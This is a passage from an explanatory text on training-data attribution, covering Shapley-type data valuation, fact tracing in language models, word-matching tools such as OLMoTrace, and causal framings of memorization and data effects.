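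They used the scores to look for wrong labels in three datasets, inspecting the lowest-scoring examples first. This found the wrong labels quickly in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well for a logistic regression but about as badly as random inspection for the other two models. They also scored 1,000 patient records used to predict cancer. Removing the highest-scoring patients and retraining made the predictions worse, and removing the lowest-scoring ones improved them.

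The method can also value whole sources of data. Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full dataset, but Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients didn't differ significantly in age, which may be why its records made the model worse.

### Beta Shapley and Banzhaf

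Many uses need only a ranking, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive constant. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) therefore drops the efficiency axiom. The remaining three axioms allow any weighting of set sizes, and the resulting family, called *semivalues*, includes both the Shapley value and leave-one-out.

Beta Shapley argues that small sets deserve more weight because one more example hardly affects a model that already has many. In tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, correct and mislabelled examples produced clearly different average gains when added to small sets. The gains were statistically indistinguishable once the sets had more than 150 examples. Raising the method's α setting moves weight towards small sets, while raising its β setting moves weight towards large ones and approaches leave-one-out in the limit.

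The *Banzhaf value*, another semivalue, gives every set equal weight. For the bridge pages, the choice of weights gives these scores:

| Method | Weight on adding A to 0, 1 and 2 other pages | Score of A (and of B) | Sum over all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta (α = 1, β = 4) | 0.07, 0.27, 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
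| Beta (α = 4, β = 1) | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value is roughly the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, note that a datamodel fitted to random halves without a regularization penalty estimates the same quantity. The Banzhaf value is much closer to a removal effect than its origin in game theory suggests, though it measures removal from about half the data rather than all of it.

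Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, recommend the Banzhaf value because it is less sensitive to the random seed than leave-one-out or the Shapley value. They valued 20 CIFAR-10 images five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one. In a search for mislabelled examples, Banzhaf did best on six of 13 datasets and Shapley on three. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf's F1 score was 0.22, the best result but still low.

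### Dividing up one training run

All these values describe a training procedure applied to many datasets. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object that people usually want to know about the particular model they trained, so they propose *In-Run Data Shapley*. It treats each training step as a separate game between the examples in the batch. A subset's performance is the change in the query's loss if only that subset had updated the weights at that step. An example's score is the sum of its shares over all steps, and the scores of all examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during the run.

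They approximate an example's share of the fall at one step by

η g_q·g_z − (η²/2) g_z·HG,

where η is the learning rate, g_q and g_z are the gradients of the loss on the query and on the example, G is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and H is the curvature of the query's loss. The first term alone, added over the run, is the idealised form of TracIn. The second term reduces the credit for examples that push the model in the same direction.

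Suppose the query's loss is ½(1 − θ)², θ starts at 0, and a batch contains two copies of a page that each move θ by 0.5. Together they lower the loss from 0.5 to 0. The first-order term gives each copy a credit of 0.5, so the total credit is twice the actual reduction. The second-order term subtracts 0.25 from each, which leaves each copy with 0.25, its fair half. If the copies come in successive batches and still move θ by 0.5 each, the first gets 0.375 and the second 0.125. Symmetry, the property that identical pages get equal shares, therefore holds only within a step.

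In-run shares also differ from the removal effects that unrolled differentiation estimates. In the run on the numbers 10, 1, 2 and 3, deleting the 10 would lower the final θ by only 0.625. But if the measured behaviour is θ itself, the in-run share of the 10 is 5, the whole distance it moved θ. The in-run calculation starts each step from the weights that training reached, so it ignores how the later steps undo most of that change.

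The method's first term adds almost nothing to training time, and both terms together roughly double it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues designed the method for plain stochastic gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, which is more common for large models. They trained a small GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and about 16% of the texts had negative scores. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less. In-run shares can therefore help choose which texts to remove, even though they don't estimate the effect of removing them.

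### Choosing data by Shapley value

Developers who can keep only some of their data often keep the examples with the highest Shapley values, which can be a poor choice. Suppose seven of ten test questions are about the bridge, which pages A and B both cover, and three are about a windmill, which only page D covers. Pages A, B and D have Shapley values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Keeping the top two, A and B, would cover only 70% of the questions, while keeping A and D would cover them all.

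Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that this problem is general. A dataset of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and the Shapley value reduces their performance to n numbers, so very different cases can produce the same scores. For any two candidate datasets, there is a case where the first performs at least as well and another where the second performs better, with identical Shapley values in both. Without further assumptions, a test that uses only these values to pick the better dataset can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing. The proof also covers leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values.

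The theorem covers every conceivable relation between data and performance, but real relations are more regular. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore also compared Data Shapley with 50,000 random subsets of each size, using logistic regression. On clean datasets, the subsets it chose were about as good as an average random subset and much worse than the best one. When many labels were wrong, they matched or beat the best random subset. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a correctly labelled example is generally at least as useful as a mislabelled one, whatever else is in the dataset. Among correctly labelled examples, usefulness depends on what the others already cover.

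Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that the problem comes from adding up scores over many test examples. For a single test example, a training example nearly always either helps or hurts, so the sum of the Shapley values in a subset predicts well whether the model will get that test example right. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate score for each test example and gives diminishing credit for further support where a subset already has plenty. A second page about the bridge would then add little, and D would be the better choice. Because Shapley values are linear, simply averaging the separate scores would give ordinary Data Shapley again. Tian, Fan and colleagues report large improvements on a range of datasets and models, with little extra computation.

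### Copying and splitting

A Shapley value also depends on how many copies of the data exist. If the owner of page B adds a second copy, each of the three copies gets 1/3, so B's owner now has 2/3 of the credit although the model has learned nothing new. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses an example like this to argue that Shapley's notion of fairness is inadequate for goods that anyone can copy. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Shapley value is open to this manipulation wherever extra data has diminishing returns. The Banzhaf value resists it, since each of the three copies would get 1/4 and B's owner would still have 1/2. Leave-one-out also resists it, but only because it gives every copy zero.

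Owners can also gain credit by splitting their data. Suppose two owners hold data that is useful only together, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If one of them divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, there are now three necessary contributors with 1/3 each, and the owner with two accounts gets 2/3. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use this case in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no method can both give every account its exact Shapley value and remove the incentive to split.

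One remedy is to group near-identical examples and divide the credit between the groups. In tests on artificial data, owners who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates received 1.74 times their honest share under ordinary Shapley and 0.96 times with grouping. Comparing examples can't reveal an owner who splits dissimilar data between accounts, so detecting this requires evidence about who controls the accounts. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric version of Data Shapley that gives copies no credit, which requires knowing which version is the original.

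### When the two rankings agree

Removal effects and fair shares put two examples in the same order if one is at least as good as the other in every setting, meaning that swapping the worse example for the better one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the dataset. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 meets this condition, since swapping a smaller number for a larger one always raises the mean. If the output with no data is 0, the two scores are:

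| Number | Fall in the mean if deleted | Shapley share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.83 |

Both columns rank the numbers in the same order, and the shares add up to the mean of 4. But the 3 has a positive share even though deleting it raises the mean, because its share includes the case where it is added first and raises the output from 0 to 3. Someone who deletes data with negative scores would delete the 3 based on its removal effect but keep it based on its share.

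In an experiment with language models, Wang, Mittal and colleagues rewrote a training text in several ways and ranked about 320,000 texts, including the original, by their influence on each version. For a light paraphrase, both In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out, ranked the original first. For a heavy paraphrase, the original's average rank was 32 with In-Run Data Shapley and 39 with influence functions. For a new text on a similar topic, the ranks were 142 and 292. They didn't retrain to check which ranking was closer to the effect of removal.

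Redundant data can make leave-one-out effects and Shapley values rank training examples in opposite orders. In the bridge and windmill example, D has the largest leave-one-out effect and the smallest Shapley value.

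## Is a document that supports an answer also one that caused it?

A footnote cites a document that supports a claim, whereas the scores described so far estimate how training data affected a model. Worledge and colleagues call identifying supporting documents *corroborative* attribution and identifying influential training data *contributive* attribution. The same document often both supports an answer and influenced the model, so readers can easily mistake evidence of support for evidence of influence.

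### Testing for support

For their example of the moon's diameter, Worledge and colleagues describe three tests of whether a source supports the answer "3,475 kilometers":

- *Exact match* requires the source to contain the same words. A page about a railway "3,475 kilometers" long would pass.
- *Valid paraphrase* requires the same claim in other words, such as "the moon measures 3,475 km across".
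- *Textual entailment* requires only that the claim follows from the source, so a page that gives the moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometres would pass.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for human judges, in which a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Judges first rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense alone. For example, if a chatbot is asked how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and replies "he was 25 years old", the judges evaluate "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". An encyclopedia paragraph with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this sentence, although the reader has to work out his age.

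The test deliberately ignores whether the source is true. A page that gives Kraków as the capital of Poland supports the answer "Kraków".

None of these tests involves the model. If another model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it, including documents that neither model trained on. Contributive attribution can name only training data, and it compares the model with one trained without the source, so its results depend on the model. (The comparison can use the loss or, as discussed earlier, the meaning of the answer.)

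Support and influence can therefore occur in any combination. In these invented examples, "influence" means that removing the document alone and retraining would change the answer:

| | Influences the answer | Doesn't influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | The only training page that gives the year a village bridge opened | One of thousands of pages that name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, or a page published after training |
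| Doesn't support the answer | A page that gives a poet's birthplace as Amsterdam, from which the model guesses that he spoke Dutch | A recipe for apple cake |

Removing all the pages about Warsaw together would move them to the other column, but they support the answer either way.

### Finding pages that state a fact

Researchers have often tested contributive methods by checking whether the methods find text that supports a model's answer, a task called *fact tracing*. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured support and influence separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 160 billion tokens of web text and used 5,415 facts as queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

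TrackStar compares the gradient of the query with the gradient of each passage. It compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them to the same magnitude, so that long passages with large gradients don't dominate. It was compared with two search methods, BM25 and Gecko. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and it doesn't use the model at all. Gecko compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning.

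To measure support, they used the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A query scores 1 if the top passage supports the fact, 1/2 if the first supporting passage comes second, and so on. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaged over the top ten passages. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all 365 million passages of the model's training data:

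| Method | MRR (Wikipedia) | Rise in probability, percentage points (Wikipedia) | MRR (training data) | Rise in probability, percentage points (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | | 0.52 | | |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more. Even training on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised that probability less than training on TrackStar's passages did.

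Both results make sense. A sentence that states a fact usually names both things involved, so a search for those names finds it. But training on any text that makes "USA" more probable in that position can make a model more likely to answer "USA". About 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer's name. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the first name. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast about gaming for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

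Passages that supported the most common facts ranked lower. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the model learned those facts early in training, so they left little trace in the final gradients.

The influence test favours TrackStar because it measures the effect of a single extra training step on the finished model, which is close to what gradient methods like TrackStar estimate. The test doesn't show which passages originally taught the model the fact. That would require retraining without them, which was too computationally demanding at this scale.

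As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training continued, TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact, which narrowed the gap between support and influence. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on such passages.

Looking for support can also help explain apparent mistakes. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5% of the model's 1,592 answers that were marked wrong. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, and both countries have one.

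### Removing the top-ranked examples

Retraining is feasible when the data in question is a small fine-tuning set. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, fine-tuned three language models on an existing fact-tracing benchmark with 285 facts, removed the top ten examples found by each method, and fine-tuned again. They compared BM25 with LESS, which compares compressed gradients:

| Model | MRR, BM25 | MRR, LESS | Facts correct without BM25's top ten | Facts correct without LESS's top ten |
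|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.680 | 0.273 | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.317 | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.850 | 0.010 | 39.3% | 29.3% |

For the largest model, LESS almost never ranked a supporting example near the top, yet removing its choices did more damage.

Jiao and colleagues argue that the benchmark favours BM25 because the supporting examples share so many words with the queries. They therefore designed a test in which they replaced an entity with a fixed wrong one, such as Canada for Italy, in half of the training examples about it. One altered example gave Canada as the country where caciocavallo cheese was created. Some models then answered "Canada" to new questions about Italy, such as where Pietro Ferrero died. The altered examples that caused this mistake share few words with the question.

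Gradient similarity with scaled gradients placed 49% to 63% of the altered examples in its top 50, compared with 24% to 31% for BM25. After removing the top ten examples for each entity and fine-tuning again, the models gave the altered answer this often:

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
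| Gradient similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

On the largest model, representation similarity and gradient similarity were almost equally good at finding altered examples, with MRRs of 0.965 and 0.970. But only gradient similarity found examples whose removal nearly eliminated the altered answers. So two methods can look equally good at retrieval even though the examples they find have very different effects on the model's answers.

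The comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the fall. Jiao and colleagues tested only questions to which the first model always gave the altered answer, and they did not try removing random examples, so some of the fall may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

They found a similar pattern with harmful data. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and tried to find them. Wildguard, a classifier for harmful text, ranked the unsafe examples better than LESS did, with an average precision of 0.83 compared with 0.63 to 0.70. But removing LESS's top 30 examples led to fewer harmful replies than removing Wildguard's top 30, for all three models and all three sets of test prompts. The results were noisy, however. In one of the nine cases, the model gave more harmful replies after LESS's top 30 were removed than it had with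 all the unsafe examples included.

### Checking influence scores against a removed property

Sindlinger and colleagues first used retraining to establish which sentences a model had learned something from, then checked whether influence scores could find those sentences.

They studied four grammatical patterns:

- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" instead of "The boy hurt herself"
- words that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore"
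- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" instead of "There are all cars"
- questions that keep "which" next to its noun, as in "Which girls ran?" instead of "Which ran girls?"

They trained models on 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing each pattern. Like Dai and colleagues, they measured accuracy on sentence pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

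They then took the pairs that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. For each pair, they ranked training sentences by the contrast in influence described earlier, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC. These are the results for 5.6 billion tokens:

| Pattern | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy without the pattern | Top ten with the pattern, gradient similarity | Top ten with the pattern, TrackStar | Top ten with the pattern, K-FAC |
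|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words needing negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Questions with "which" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every pattern. BM25 matched K-FAC on questions and did worse on quantifiers and negation, but it was right every time on reflexives. This is unsurprising, because BM25 matches words, so a search for "himself" finds sentences that contain "himself".

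Retraining was necessary because models don't always learn a pattern from the sentences that contain it. When the training data had only 68 million tokens, removing reflexives from it raised accuracy on reflexives from 58.1% to 61.7%. Removing quantifiers after "there" had a small effect, possibly because the filter caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They trained one pair of models on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and kept only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing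 both names, and sentences containing only one if that name was fairly rare.

| | Openly licensed text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the full model | 113 | 659 |
| Of these, still correct after the removal | 61 | 398 |
| Highest share of top-ten sentences with both names | 35% | 26% |

Even with the sentences stating them removed from the training text, the model still got more than half of the learned facts right. The filter may have missed some statements of these facts, or the model may have guessed correctly from the remaining text. Removing sentences also changed answers to other questions. With most mentions of "Warsaw" gone, the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic changed from Warsaw to Prague, which is correct.

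TrackStar did best on facts. Its scores were far better than chance, since all the removed sentences made up only about 1% of either corpus. But most highly ranked sentences did not state the fact. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

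Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, the reverse of Chang and colleagues' result. The difference comes from ranking documents by the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the last word, so contrasting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used the correct sentence alone.

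A highly ranked sentence that lacks the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, since "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The retraining experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests that such indirect sentences matter. Sindlinger and colleagues verified the effect of removing all the relevant sentences together, not each one alone, so their low percentages partly reflect the difference between those two questions. They also used only one random seed per setting and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences.

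### Matching a model's words to its training text

Influence scores take too much computation to calculate over trillions of training tokens for every reply. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that instead finds passages of a reply that appear word for word in the training data. It covers the full training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these models, that is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

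The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, it looks up where the reply from that word onward would fall in that order. The longest match must be next to that place, so one lookup is enough. The tool then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation using BM25.

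If a reply contains the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open a training document with the same words and follow its link to the original web page. This helps with checking facts, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply, or as evidence or citations for it. They chose word matching because they assumed that training text that overlaps with a reply is likely to have influenced it. This is plausible for a long, unusual passage but much less so for a sentence found on thousands of pages, from which the tool picks ten at random. Worledge and colleagues suggest requiring both an exact match and a high influence score before concluding that a model has memorized a source.

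The absence of a match doesn't rule out copying either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name broke the copied code into shorter pieces, which also appeared in many unrelated documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool's MRR was 30 to 45 points (out of 100) below that of a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code.

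### Documents in the prompt

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. Developers can test the influence of such a document directly by deleting it from the prompt and running the same model again, without retraining.

Suppose the prompt contains a leaflet about a village bridge, and the model gives the year in the leaflet with probability 0.95. If removing the leaflet lowers the probability to 0.02, the leaflet both supports the answer and influenced it. Now suppose the prompt contains an encyclopedia entry that names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. If removing the entry lowers the probability of "Warsaw" only from 0.99 to 0.98, the entry supports the answer but hardly influenced it, because the model had already learned the fact in training. *ContextCite* (2024) acknowledges that its method can give a supporting source a low score for this reason.

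That method applies the datamodels approach of Ilyas and colleagues to the prompt instead of the training set. It deletes random selections of sentences, records how probable the original reply is each time, and fits a linear function to the results, according to *SelfCite* (2025). Users can check the fit by testing its predictions on further deletions.

Redundant sentences are a problem here too, and the method can miss indirect influence. Suppose a reply reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The prompt gives the year of birth, but the model can compute the age from its own first sentence. Deleting the year from the prompt while keeping that sentence therefore barely affects the age, and the method may identify no source for it.

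Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Documents found this way could have influenced the answer only through training, not through the prompt.

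## What makes the effect of training data a causal effect?

The claim that an encyclopedia entry raised the probability of "Warsaw" is causal. Statisticians usually express such claims with *potential outcomes*. A patient in a drug trial would have outcome Y(1) if they took the drug and outcome Y(0) if they didn't. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

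For training data, the treatment is the dataset and the outcome is a measurement of the trained model. If Y(D) is the probability of "Warsaw" after training on dataset D, the effect of including the entry is Y(D) − Y(D without the entry). The same notation works for other parts of training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses a whole training stage as the treatment.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but developers can return a model to its initial weights and train it again without a given training example. If they also fix every random choice, they can observe both outcomes for the same training run. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) points out that one outcome is still missing when retraining takes too much computation, and that a difference between two runs is a causal effect only if everything else was equal.

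### Everything else equal

Developers who delete an example also have to decide what the rest of training should look like. In the model that trains on the numbers 10, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, θ starts at 0, each step moves it halfway to the next number, and it ends at 2.75. Deleting the 10 can have any of these effects:

| What happens after the 10 is gone | Final θ | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
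| Train on 1, 2 and 3 in the same order | 2.13 | −0.63 |
| Use another seed, so that θ starts at 2 | 2.38 | −0.38 |
| Reshuffle the numbers to 3, 2, 1 | 1.38 | −1.38 |
| Keep four steps by returning to the 1 | 1.56 | −1.19 |
| Put a second 3 in the place of the 10 | 2.31 | −0.44 |
| Retune the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.8 | 2.75 | 0.00 |

Single-model attribution keeps the seed, data order and settings fixed. But if the developers would have retuned the learning rate for the new data, the effect of their decision to change the data includes the effect of retuning.

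The number of steps matters for real models too. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the Pythia language models. Pythia's developers trained one version on the 300 billion tokens of the Pile and another on the 207 billion that remained after they removed duplicates. To keep the number of steps the same, they went through the smaller dataset about one and a half times. Comparing the two versions measures the combined effect of removing duplicates and repeating the remaining text more.

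Murata and colleagues say that their group scores are counterfactual only in an operational sense, because the scores compare models trained with and without a group. They don't claim to show what would have happened to one particular model. Showing that would require holding fixed every random event that the data didn't influence.

### Interference between examples

Causal studies usually assume that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on which other units receive the treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. It can occur in vaccine trials, because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours.

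Interference is unavoidable when the units are training examples, because they all change the same weights. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) describes the general solution, which is to let each unit's potential outcome depend on every unit's treatment. The effect of page A about the village bridge is then 1 if its duplicate, page B, is missing and 0 if page B is present. Leave-one-out uses the effect with B present, and datamodels average it over random selections of the other examples.

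The bridge pages are also a case of what philosophers call *overdetermination*, in which each of several causes would have been enough alone. If two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, removing just one would not have saved the house. So if we count a fire as a cause only when the house would have survived without it, neither fire is a cause.

A training example can be a necessary or a sufficient cause of a model's behaviour. It is *necessary* if the model loses the behaviour without it, and *sufficient* if adding it to data with no other source of the behaviour produces the behaviour. Page A is sufficient but not necessary. The page that places Warsaw on the Vistula is necessary for answering which river flows through Poland's capital, but it isn't sufficient, because the model also needs a page that names the capital.

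Removing data tests whether it is necessary for an effect, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. Sindlinger and colleagues' models retained some facts after filtering, so the removed sentences weren't necessary for those facts, but they might have been sufficient.

The order of training also complicates attribution. Suppose the model learns the year the bridge opened from page A, so page B, which comes later, changes nothing. If the developers delete A, the model learns the year from B instead. Both pages therefore score zero under leave-one-out, even though the model learned the year from A in the actual run. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley track each page's contribution during that run and give A most of the credit, so their scores reflect how the model came to know the year.

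### Random inclusion

Choosing at random which examples to include prevents *confounding*, in which something else affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares designs with and without this randomization. A membership inference attack guesses whether a text was in a model's training data, for example from how low the model's loss on it is. The paper defines memorization as the causal effect that including a text in training has on the attack's score.

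| Design | Equivalent in medicine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new model for each text, and toss a coin to decide whether to include it | Randomized trial | Many training runs |
| Toss a coin for each of many texts, then train one model | Randomized trial with interference | Each text affects the scores of the others |
| Compare known training texts with texts the model never saw | Observational study with interference | The two sets of texts may differ in other ways |

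The one-run design provably still gives accurate averages if training is stable enough that swapping one example barely changes the model's average loss on new text or its loss on any other training text. Regularized convex models meet the first condition, and networks that fit their training data almost perfectly come close to meeting the second.

The third design can greatly overstate memorization. One experiment fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then used an attack to tell these apart from titles from the second Trump administration. The attack's AUC was above 0.95, which suggests heavy memorization. The AUC was only about 0.6 when the comparison used Biden titles left out of training, so most of the apparent memorization came from differences in language between the two administrations.

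To correct for differences between the unseen and training texts, researchers trained a classifier to estimate how closely each unseen text resembled the training texts, and gave more weight to the closer matches. This brought the AUC close to 0.6. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correction removed most of the signal for scientific papers and code. It works only if some unseen texts resemble each kind of training text.

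The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues use the one-run design for pretraining. In ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it is simple or because it was repeated. To separate the two explanations, Wei and colleagues inserted each text a random number of times, so simple sentences have no more inserted copies on average than complicated ones. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, since otherwise a text with zero inserted copies might still have appeared in training. To check for interference, they trained three extra models, each with only one kind of inserted text.

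### When a model meets a text

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the point at which a model is trained on a text is random even if nobody planned an experiment. Lesci and colleagues used this *natural experiment* to estimate memorization without training any models.

Their method, *difference-in-differences*, comes from econometrics. It compares how much the model improves on a batch of text after reading it with how much it improves over the same period on text it never reads:

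effect = (batch after − batch before) − (unread text after − unread text before).

Suppose the average log probability of the sequences in a batch rises from −5,200 to −5,150 when the model trains on them, while the average for sequences it doesn't train on rises from −5,300 to −5,280. The effect of training on the batch is 50 − 20 = 30. Comparing only the final values would give 130, because the batch's average was already 100 higher at the start.

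The method assumes that, if the model hadn't read the batch, its performance on the batch and on the unread text would have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model reads it. The method can estimate only the average effect for a batch, since the change in performance on a single text could have other causes.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They sampled about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, and measured the log probability of each at 96 checkpoints during the first pass through the data.

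The immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in training and followed the learning rate. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The smallest model showed no detectable lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was no longer statistically significant, and memorization was strongest for the most recent batches. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and its pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from that in the 410-million-parameter model.

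These results describe particular models, whereas Feldman's memorization scores average over many runs. They also cover only how a text affects the model's prediction of that same text. Lesci and colleagues point out that treating a model's recitation of a text as proof of memorization assumes the model couldn't have produced it without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but a model may be able to guess a short or predictable one.

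### How often a fact appears

Many researchers compare how often a fact appears in the training data with how well models know it. This takes little computation, but facts that appear often may differ from rare ones in other ways. Suppose a model answers these shares of questions correctly:

| | Often-stated facts | Rarely stated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 40% | 30% |

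Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about often-stated facts and 40% on questions about rarely stated facts, but 80% of the questions in the first group are easy, compared with 20% in the second. Frequency appears to raise the score by 40 points, but among questions of equal difficulty it raises the score by only 10.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) notes that in multiple-choice tests, an option's popularity is confounded with the difficulty of the question and the plausibility of the answers. Counting mentions is also hard, because a search for "Warsaw" misses a sentence about "the Polish capital". *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of a person, place or thing whatever the wording, which gives more accurate frequencies than matching strings.

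*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) used retraining to test whether relevant documents in the training data help a model answer trivia questions. It grouped the questions by their number of relevant documents, sampled 100 from each group, removed all the documents relevant to the sampled questions and trained a new model. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both the original and new models did poorly, so removal made little difference. This supports a causal link between the documents and the answers, but the experiment did not test smaller changes, such as removing half of the relevant documents.

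Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to find causal effects without retraining. They asked whether a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with whichever place appears most often near Obama's name, such as Chicago. They drew a graph of which factors they believed affected which others, then adjusted for the confounders it identified using

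P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z),

where do(X) means setting X by intervention and z runs over the values of the confounders. The calculation in the table above, where the effect fell from 40 points to 10, is an example.

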